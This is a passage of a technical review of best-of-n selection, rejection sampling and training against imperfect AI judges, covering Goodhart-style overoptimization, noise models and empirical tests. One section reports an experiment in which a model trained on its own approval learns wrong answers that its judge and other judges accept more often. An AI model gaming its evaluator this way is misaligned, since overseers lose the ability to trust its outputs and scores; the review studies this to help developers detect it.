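The conclusion changes because average quality depends on how much better one output is than another, while the win rate depends only on which is better. Suppose 99% of a model's outputs have qualities between 0.50 and 0.51, and the other 1% have a quality of 1. Always selecting one of the exceptional outputs gives an average quality of 1 and a win rate of 99.5%, while always selecting the best ordinary output gives 0.51 and 99%. A judge that underrates the exceptional outputs can therefore reduce average quality by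 almost half but the win rate by only half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on such rare outputs.

The papers also make different assumptions about the judge. Doubling all the judge's scores would change ε but not which outputs it selects, which is one reason Sriraman and Block prefer to count wrongly ordered pairs. The two theorems are consistent. When outputs are either right or wrong, average quality and win rate are effectively the same measure, and both papers find that best-of-n is close to optimal with the right n. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, which all used right-or-wrong answers, their cautious rule often had no statistically significant advantage over best-of-n.

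Measuring quality by win rate also leaves less to gain from a large n. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n can't beat a random output more than n/(n + 1) of the time, because the random output has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 outputs. That limit is already 94% at n = 16, so increasing n to 1,000 raises it by less than six percentage points, while the possible harm from the judge's errors continues to grow.

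Win rate is probably the better measure for a chatbot whose answers are all acceptable and differ mainly in style. Average quality is safer for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because win rate can count a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as one loss each.

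## When more samples lower true quality

In the normal model, the selected output keeps improving as n grows, even though its score overstates its quality more and more. Overstatement alone therefore can't explain why true quality peaked and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. True quality falls only if the outputs with the highest scores are worse than outputs that score slightly lower.

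### Quality at each score quantile

Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at quantile u, where u is again the share of random outputs to the same prompt that score lower. With a useful judge, Q(u) rises over most of the range. Since best-of-n gives quantile u the weight n·u^(n−1), the average true quality of the selected output is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Suppose the answers a judge scores in the lower half are right 20% of the time, those between the median and the 99th percentile 60%, and those in the top 1% only 10%. The table compares this judge with an otherwise identical one whose top 1% are right 60% of the time.

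| n | Selected answer is right | Without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 56.4% | 59.4% |
| 16 | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 6, and from n = 53 onward the developer would do better to pick an answer at random.

To see why the curve turns, consider what one more sample adds. It changes the result only if it outscores the current best. Gui and colleagues show that the average change is

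V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n·(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u. The factor u^n·(1 − u) is the probability that the best of the first n samples lies below u and the new one above it. This probability is never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. In the example, Q rises by 40 percentage points at the median and drops by 50 at the 99th percentile. The seventh sample has a 0.8% chance of lifting the result past the median and a 0.9% chance of lifting it past the 99th percentile, so on balance it does harm.

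The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so a decline around n = 100 must come mainly from a fall in Q near the top 1% of scores. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, then once an extra sample stops helping, no later one will help. Q averaged over many prompts may have more than one peak, for instance when it peaks at a low quantile on easy prompts and at a high one on hard prompts.

As with agreement, a fault that affects only the highest scores has little effect at small n. If it affects the top share d of scores, it starts to matter as n approaches 1/d. At n = 1/d, about 63% of selected outputs come from that share. In the example, d is 1%, and the fault causes a loss of 2 percentage points at n = 4 and 32 points at n = 100.

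### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed noise

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the judge's errors. Suppose again that the score is quality plus independent noise. Let quality be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with half of all random answers right. An answer with score s is either right, with noise of s − 1, or wrong, with noise of s. If p is the probability density of the noise, the odds that the answer is right are p(s − 1)/p(s). A high score is therefore good evidence that an answer is right only if an error of size s is much rarer than an error of size s − 1.

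The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right under three kinds of noise. The normal noise has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|z|), which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The last column uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed: its density falls off more slowly than any exponential.

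| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal noise, each equal increase in the size of an error makes it rarer by a larger factor than the last. An error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly right. As n grows, the selected output approaches the best possible quality, but slowly, because normal noise rarely produces such high scores. Gui and colleagues prove that the share of wrong selections shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

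With this Laplace noise, each extra unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor, e (about 2.7), so an answer that scores 100 is no more likely to be right than one that scores 2. V quickly levels off at 73%, after which more samples neither help nor hurt. If only 20% of random answers were right, V would level off at about 40%.

With heavy-tailed noise, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence that an answer is right. Moderately high scores are still informative, which is why selection helps at first. In this example, the selected answer is right 50% of the time at n = 1 and about 73% of the time at the peak, which Gui and colleagues place at n = 11. By their formula, it is right about 66% of the time at n = 100 and 58% at n = 1,000. Eventually the selected answer is no better than a random choice. Tripling the size of the noise leaves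 the peak at n = 11 but lowers the accuracy there. The peak's position depends more on the weight of the tail. The best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, which gives a heavier tail, and between 22 and 24 with five degrees of freedom.

Extra samples can't lower Q, whatever the distribution of quality, if the judge's noise is log-concave. This means that with each equal increase in the size of a positive error, such errors become rarer by a factor that never shrinks. Laplace noise is the boundary case, because its factor stays constant. Gui and colleagues prove that for any noise that isn't log-concave, there is at least one mixture of good and bad outputs for which Q falls at some point as samples are added.

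*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already proved a version of the heavy-tailed result. It considers a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the outputs that pass approaches the average for random outputs. If the noise has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Most of the paper concerns training a model against a judge with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. In that setting, heavy-tailed errors allow a model to reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no better than it.

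"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome in best-of-n. The developer wastes the extra samples and loses the improvement a smaller n would have brought, but the output is still about as good as a single random one.

Gui and colleagues checked the theory in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of noise and six levels of correlation between score and quality. In each setting they drew 20,000 sets of candidates and tried n up to 512. In the main third of the settings, quality was spread evenly over a fixed range. There, the selected candidate's true quality never fell as n grew with normal or Laplace noise, but it fell at all six correlations with Student's t noise of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it rose all the way to n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

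A better judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later drop by about 40%. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show which kind of noise real judges have.

### Noise that is larger for bad outputs

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real judges and found little sign of them. They used Starling 7B, a reward model, to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for sequences of words and symbols that would get extreme scores, but found only modest scores. Neither test measures the errors directly, but a judge with heavy-tailed errors would usually have heavy-tailed scores.

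Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though light-tailed noise that is independent of quality should never lower it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the judge's errors depend on quality. For example, a judge may score good answers consistently and bad ones erratically.

Suppose half of all answers are right. The judge's scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. The judge scores right answers higher on average, but the highest scores mostly go to wrong answers because their scores vary more.

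| Score | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 2% |

If wrong answers get noisier scores than right ones, the selected answer becomes almost certain to be wrong as n grows, which is worse than a random choice. This can happen even when the noise is normal, with no heavy tail. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, so at extreme scores a difference in variance outweighs any difference in the mean. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when the noise is normal and its spread depends on quality, the quality of the selected output approaches the level with the noisiest scores. If that level is below average, selecting from a large enough n gives worse results than not selecting at all.

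Yano and colleagues estimate where the turn comes by finding the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one. For normal scores this is roughly

n* = exp(D²/(2E²)),

where D is the lead of right answers in mean score and E is the excess of the wrong answers' standard deviation over that of the right ones. In the example, D is 1 and E is 0.5, so n* is about 7. If D were 2, n* would be about 3,000. A moderate improvement in the judge can therefore move the decline beyond any n a developer would use.

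In 12 further simulations, Gui and colleagues made the noise depend on quality. When the noise was larger for good outputs, quality was highest at n = 512 at all six correlations. When it was larger for bad outputs, quality peaked between n = 4 and n = 32 and then clearly fell at four of the six. In the worst case, the outputs selected at n = 512 were worse than random ones. In another of the four, the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a judge can be accurate on average and still fail this way.

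Errors can also depend on quality in other ways. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the judge makes errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of the average. At each level of quality in that range, the errors are normally distributed and average zero. Outputs with extreme scores are still only average in quality, because large errors on mediocre outputs are more common than exceptional quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which quality follows an exponential distribution and the error is heavy-tailed and depends on quality. As the score rises, expected quality falls to zero, the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a lighter tail doesn't guarantee safety when errors depend on quality.

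In practice, wrong answers tend to have more variable scores than right ones. Yano and colleagues used a public collection with 10,000 answers to each mathematics or programming problem and scored them with six reward models. Across the 18 combinations of reward model and answer set (six models, three sets), right answers always had the higher mean score, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Across individual problems, wrong answers had both a lower mean and a larger variance about 71% of the time. If scores were exactly normal, accuracy on those problems would eventually fall toward zero as more answers were sampled.

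Yet overall accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 for each of the four judges with complete results. With the largest Skywork judge (8 billion parameters), it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. One likely reason is that n* is very large for many problems. Another is that the scores aren't normally distributed. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side, which increases their variance without producing many high scores.

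The average also hides large losses on some problems. On the problems where Yano and colleagues found overoptimization, accuracy with the same judge fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Gains on other problems outweighed these losses, so a developer who looked only at the overall curve would have no reason to stop adding samples.

### Tests on real judges

Best-of-n uses only the order of a judge's scores, so the tail of those scores is a poor guide to how well the judge will work for best-of-n. For the same reason, bounding the scores doesn't help best-of-n, although Kwa and colleagues note that it can prevent the heavy-tail problem in training.

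Whether more samples lower true quality depends on how common right and wrong answers are among the top scores. The odds that an answer with a given score is right equal the odds for a random answer, multiplied by how common that score is among right answers and divided by how common it is among wrong ones. This follows from Bayes' rule and needs no assumption about noise. Gui and colleagues therefore measured how often the top-scoring answers were right and compared this with the average for the same prompts.

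Their clearest decline on mathematics was the one described earlier on MATH-500, where the judge, Tulu-3 8B, saw only the answer and accuracy fell by six percentage points after n = 4 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). The answers in the judge's top 1% were right 3.1 points less often than average, but 5.4 points more often when it also saw the question.

The unusual format, in which the answer took the place of the user's message, is a more likely cause than the missing question. When a placeholder replaced the question in the usual format, the top-scoring 1% of answers were again better than average. Even pairing each answer with the wrong question produced no clear decline. The top-scoring answers in the failed test were also shorter than the others and less likely to contain a marked final answer, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure. The failed test illustrates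 how true quality declines when the top-scoring 1% of answers are bad, but few developers would use a judge in that way.

In six of the 65 combinations of judge and task that Gui and colleagues examined, the outputs with the top eighth of judge scores were worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. In the table, ranking accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect program, in which the judge scores the correct program higher.

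| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Top eighth compared with average | Best n | Loss between best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
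| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B shows a statistically clear rise and then fall in true quality as the number of samples, n, grows. With Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B, quality fell as soon as n exceeded 1, and for the remaining two judges the losses could be due to chance. The four judges with a best n of 1 all ranked right programs above wrong ones less than half the time, so even a second sample made the result worse. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of the six judges, so size did not prevent the problem.

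The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Among programs by Llama-3-8B, those that Eurus-7B scored in the top eighth were 13.0 points better than average. Among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth were 12.7 points worse than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between the peak and n = 32. The results for the other five judges also changed sign depending on the model. A developer who switches to a new model therefore has to test the judge again, even if the judge and the tasks stay the same.

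The wrong programs with top scores looked more professional than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, a description of what the function does, and an explanation outside the code. They less often contained examples or checks of their own output. Gui and colleagues didn't alter these features to see whether the scores changed, so something else that tends to occur with them may have misled the judges.

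### How far the tests reach

Declines seem uncommon with judges of this kind, with six failures in 65 combinations. But the rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On the programming problems, 6 of the 13 judges had a bad top eighth, and code is one of the main uses of best-of-n. Developers who can run unit tests have some protection, because they can discard failing programs before the judge chooses. The data are also old for late 2026, since all four models that wrote the answers date from 2024. Newer judges may do better on such short programs.

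Declines also occur outside programming. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that accuracy under best-of-n fell at large n on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Those results come from selected configurations, so they don't show how often such declines happen.

Ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good a warning sign as the top scores. For each combination, Gui and colleagues chose a limit on n using half the prompts and tested it on the other half. The limit clearly improved accuracy in 9 of 130 tests. They then measured how well different statistics separated these 9 from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The top eighth of scores reached 0.983 and ranking accuracy 0.972, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, reached only 0.355.

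In these data, the judges with bad top scores were also bad at ranking in general, which weakens the practical case for examining the top scores separately, at least up to n = 32. The two measures should diverge more at larger n, because the result then depends on a smaller share of the scores, and that share has less influence on the average.

No set of test answers can rule out a decline at an n larger than the set. Suppose a judge's errors are normally distributed except on one answer in 100,000, where they are heavy-tailed. At n = 32, these rare errors can change at most about 0.03% of selections, so no realistic test would detect them. As n grows, however rare they are, they eventually account for nearly all the highest scores, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of a random choice. Gui and colleagues prove that for any quality curve measured up to some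 n, there is another that is practically identical up to that point but later falls back to the average.

That is a reason not to extrapolate beyond the values of n tested, but tests are still useful within that range. If accuracy keeps rising up to n = 32 on a representative set of prompts, a developer has good evidence for using n = 32 on similar prompts. To use n = 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 1,000 labelled answers to each test prompt, which is feasible with unit tests but rarely with human labels.

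## Rejection sampling and repeated rounds of selection

Unlike best-of-n with a large n, rejection sampling that stops at the first accepted output doesn't favour the outputs the judge scores highest, because any score above the cutoff is enough. Allowing more attempts per prompt can still lower the accuracy of accepted outputs, because the extra attempts go mostly to hard prompts, where the judge's acceptances are more often mistakes.

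### Sampling until the judge accepts

On a single prompt with independent samples, further attempts don't change the chance that an accepted output is right. That chance is the precision from the accept-or-reject example. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right output within N attempts as

p·(1 − (1 − s)^N),

where p is the precision and s is the chance that the judge accepts a random output. The second factor is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N. However many attempts the developer allows, the result can't exceed the precision.

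Samples drawn after the first acceptance are therefore wasted. In simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance solved about as many problems as drawing every planned sample, while using 5–25% less of the budget.

If the judge gives graded scores, the developer can also raise the cutoff. Accepting only the top quarter of scores takes four samples on average and always returns an output from that quarter. Best-of-4 also uses four samples but returns an output from the top quarter only 68% of the time. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that rejection sampling does better for the same amount of computing if higher scores mean better outputs. It also proves that the two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited computing, and that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many. In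 practice, the top quarter starts at a different score on each prompt, so a single cutoff may accept nearly everything on one prompt and almost nothing on the next.

Neither method is always better. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined score from several judges was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that LLM judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for answers accepted in a single call to a judge. The two methods used different judges, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the selection rule.

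### Prompts of unequal difficulty

Suppose a model answers half of all prompts correctly 50% of the time and never answers the other half correctly. The judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. For each prompt, the developer samples until the judge accepts an output or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

| Limit on attempts | Prompts with an accepted output | Prompts with a right accepted output | Accepted outputs that are right |
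|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 24% | 76% |
| 2 | 48% | 35% | 73% |
| 4 | 65% | 43% | 66% |
| 8 | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| 16 | 91% | 45% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 45% | 45% |

On the easier prompts, 90% of accepted outputs are right, whatever the limit on attempts. On the hard prompts, every accepted output is wrong, but the judge has a 10% chance of accepting each attempt, so with enough attempts it accepts an output for all of them. By the eighth attempt, nearly all the easier prompts have an accepted output, so almost everything the judge accepts after that is a wrong answer to a hard prompt.

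The number of rejections therefore helps predict whether an accepted output is right. An output accepted on the first attempt is right 76% of the time, while one accepted after four rejections is right only 26% of the time, because a prompt that leads to four rejections is probably hard. A developer who records only the final acceptance loses this information.

Real prompts do differ this much. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

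Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took before an automatic checker had accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one. Human experts then re-examined a sample of the accepted answers. They judged 28% of them wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. The paper describes many of these answers as lucky guesses, which reach the right result through faulty reasoning. Two language models that re-examined accepted answers found the same trend but far fewer errors. The stricter model judged 12%, 18% and 24% wrong, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the error rate by about half.

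A judge's strictness may also vary with the difficulty of the prompt. Iyengar found that a judge of code patches was more lenient on easy problems. Such a judge accepts fewer wrong patches to hard problems, which slows the fall in accuracy. Accuracy still falls if attempts are unlimited and the judge accepts even a small share of wrong patches.

### Unit tests and the cost of mistakes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this ceiling in 2024, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, with unit tests as the judge. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems whose original tests miss many bugs, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem, kept those that passed the original tests, and counted a program as right if it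 also passed the extended tests. One wrong program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed the bug because they used only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

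The best limit on attempts depends on how much worse a wrong program is than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a right program, 0 when no program passed, and a penalty of 0 to 8 points for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and across their tests it was often below 10. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model. With no penalty, extra attempts did no harm, because a wrong program scored the same as no program. The best limit also varied between models, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. At low penalties, it was much higher for the Code Llama models than for Llama-3.1-70B.

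They also built a simple model with two levels of difficulty, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of the problems are easy, and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An attempt at a hard problem therefore produces a correct program 13% of the time and a wrong program that passes about 22% of the time, so it loses points on average if the penalty for a wrong program that passes is above 0.6. With a penalty of 1, a second attempt is still worthwhile, because some of the remaining problems are easy ones that Llama failed by chance. A third attempt isn't, because by then most of the easy problems have a passing program.

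### Stronger models and more convincing mistakes

Iyengar reports replicating the link between a model's ability and false positives, but the new result appears to show the opposite relationship. HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and this false-positive rate was 0.97.

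The two papers use the same term for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is higher for strong models. Both can be true because strong models write few wrong programs, but the bugs in those programs tend to be subtle. Suppose GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 15% of the time, and the tests accepted every right program. With the false-positive rates above, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 8% of Vicuna-7B's.

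The HumanEval and MBPP results come from a reanalysis of programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so they aren't independent evidence. For independent evidence from CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the public tests and the full tests, and again found that stronger models had higher false-positive rates.

For judges that give scores, the effect may come largely from the cutoff. Iyengar compared wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate cutoff for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right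 or wrong. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore reset the cutoff. Unit tests have no cutoff to reset, so the developer would have to write better tests.

### Training on accepted outputs

When a developer trains a model on its accepted outputs, the next round samples from the trained model. In the simplest case, the trained model produces outputs in the same proportions as the accepted set. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right output on a given prompt by t/f, where t is the judge's true-positive rate and f is its false-positive rate. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a model that is right 20% of the time would be right 70% of the time after one round and 96% after two.

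Training with an imperfect judge can therefore still improve a model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a reward. In its theory, wrong answers disappear if the judge's true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate, and become dominant if it is lower. In the first case, the judge's mistakes mainly slow learning. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards showed the predicted boundary between these outcomes.

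This result assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same during training and that the model is sometimes right. On a prompt the model never gets right, every accepted output is a mistake, and training on it only makes the model more likely to repeat it. More attempts bring in more outputs from hard prompts, so they might make the training data worse.

Rao and colleagues tested this with repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 2 or 16 answers, and training used one accepted and one rejected answer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

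| Model | 2 answers per problem | 16 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 56.9% |

Sampling more answers hurt one model slightly, helped another slightly and made almost no difference to the third. The researchers then replaced 20% of the known answers with the number 0, so that the checker would accept some wrong answers. The Llama model produced a false "0" in 28.1% of cases with 16 tries, compared with 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds, its accuracy was 19.1% with 16 tries and 12.7% with two, probably because 16 tries also produced about four times as many training pairs. A training set with more mistakes can therefore be better if it is also much larger.

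### A model trained on its own verdicts

The judge's error rates can change during training even if the judge itself doesn't, because the model may learn to make mistakes that the judge misses. Zhou, whose best-of-16 test on programs involved no training, also ran an experiment with training. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and judged them itself without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds of this and repeated the whole experiment three times. The model had to answer without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low.

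On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. A control experiment used the same data and training method but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead of the judge's approval. In that experiment, the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. This is strong evidence that rewarding approval, rather than DPO in general, caused the inflation.

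Selection alone would have produced a different pattern. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If all problems had been equally hard, choosing among the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%. The judge would have approved every chosen answer, but it would still have accepted 65% of the wrong answers in a random sample of the model's outputs.

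Training raised that rate. Zhou had the original, untrained judge score wrong answers from before and after training on a sample of 128 test problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The rate rose from 44% to 93% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 60% to 89% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Since the judge was the same each time, the answers must have become more convincing. They weren't longer, and the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average.

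Judges that had no part in the training were also more likely to accept the new mistakes. A Llama judge's false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. So the model had learned more than the quirks of one judge.

These experiments deliberately used a setting with many wrong answers. When the models could reason before answering, they were 76–88% accurate before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The inflation also doesn't always occur. With a Gemma model as both writer and judge, approval rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two, although only the random seed differed. A developer who finds no inflation in one training run can't assume that the next run will be the same.

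After training, selection still favours outputs that the judge overrates, and the judge also makes more mistakes on random outputs. Agreement measured before training doesn't account for either problem. Labelling a fresh random sample from the trained model would reveal the higher error rate, but the developer would need to label selected outputs to measure the combined effect.

### Self-improvement loops

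A system can also improve without any change to its weights, for example by rewriting its own instructions and keeping a new version if it scores higher. Hu and Tang, whose Qwen models did this, give a formula for how much the best-measured change in a round is overrated:

average overstatement = (1 − k)·σ·M + C.

This is the optimizer's curse in the normal model, with one extra term, C. σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains in a round, excluding any error they all share. k is the shrinkage factor, the share of σ² that comes from real differences between the changes. M is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are changes, or 1.03 for four changes. C is the average shared error, which arises because the system compares every change with the same current version on the same questions. It is zero if the questions are new each round. If the real gains and the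 noise each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and C is zero, then σ is 7.1 points, k is 1/2, and the highest measured gain among four changes exceeds that change's real gain by 3.6 points on average.

The formula covers the best-measured change whether or not the system keeps it. Keeping only changes with a positive measured gain makes the overstatement worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose a single change lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change looks like an improvement only if the error is above +5, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 7.6 points, or 1.53 standard deviations, so the system records an average gain of 2.6 points for a change that lowers accuracy by 5.

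Harmful changes were common in these loops. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the current version. In the pre-registered study, loops that reused the same 16 questions finished with scores on them 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Using more questions also led to better instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, the real gains were small regardless of the number of questions.

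GEPA, an existing tool for rewriting instructions, had the same problem. When it used 16 questions to choose between versions, the apparent gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

Hu and Tang then tested whether stricter rules for accepting changes would help. One rule used results from earlier runs to estimate which changes were likely to be real improvements. Another chose the best change on half the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, systems using these rules finished 2.1 and 1.6 points below systems that kept any better-scoring change, though neither difference was statistically clear. A standard significance test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models, because it rejected many useful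 changes.

Reusing the questions may explain why extra strictness didn't help. If luck on those questions inflated the current version's score, a new version has to beat that inflated score, so the simple rule is already stricter than it looks. The measurements fit this explanation, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

All of these loops scored answers against known labels. If an AI judge consistently favored a certain kind of answer, adding questions wouldn't remove that bias, and the system could learn to exploit it.

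A separate check at the end worked better than stricter acceptance rules. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 questions that were not used in the selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used, and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as a typical gain. A developer would need several hundred unused questions to confirm an improvement of only a few points.

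## What certified agreement promises after selection

A certificate's guarantee already accounts for the possibility that the judge did unusually well on the labelled calibration examples by chance. But it doesn't account for selection, because the calculation assumes that new cases come from the same source as those examples.

### Calculating a certificate

Jung and colleagues certify judges that compare two outputs. The judge gives each verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1, and abstains if its confidence is below a threshold. The developer chooses two error levels, α and δ. α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the verdicts the judge gives. δ is the acceptable risk that the calibration set is misleading and the true rate is above α.

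To find the threshold, the developer starts with a very strict one and counts the calibration cases that pass it and the disagreements among them. If the true disagreement rate is R, the number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound on the rate is the largest R for which the probability of seeing no more disagreements than were observed is at least δ. If the bound is at most α, the developer tries a slightly looser threshold. The developer stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds α and keeps the one before it. The table gives an invented example with α and δ both at 10%.

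| Confidence threshold | Cases that pass | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 20 | 8% | 10.7% |

The developer keeps 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the bound isn't.

Trying many thresholds on the same data would normally require a correction, since a bad one might pass by luck. The fixed order makes this unnecessary. Take the strictest threshold whose true disagreement rate is above α. The developer can end up with a bad threshold only if this one passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The guarantee is therefore

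P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a collection of online posts for which people had compared pairs of summaries. They used 500 calibration examples, a target agreement of 90% and a δ of 10%. They used three judges in sequence, starting with the small model Mistral-7B. Cases on which it abstained went to GPT-3.5, and those on which both abstained went to GPT-4. They allotted each judge a third of δ to keep the total risk of a bad threshold within 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the judges gave verdicts on an average of 55.7% of the test cases, and their agreement with people reached the target in 90.8% of the splits.

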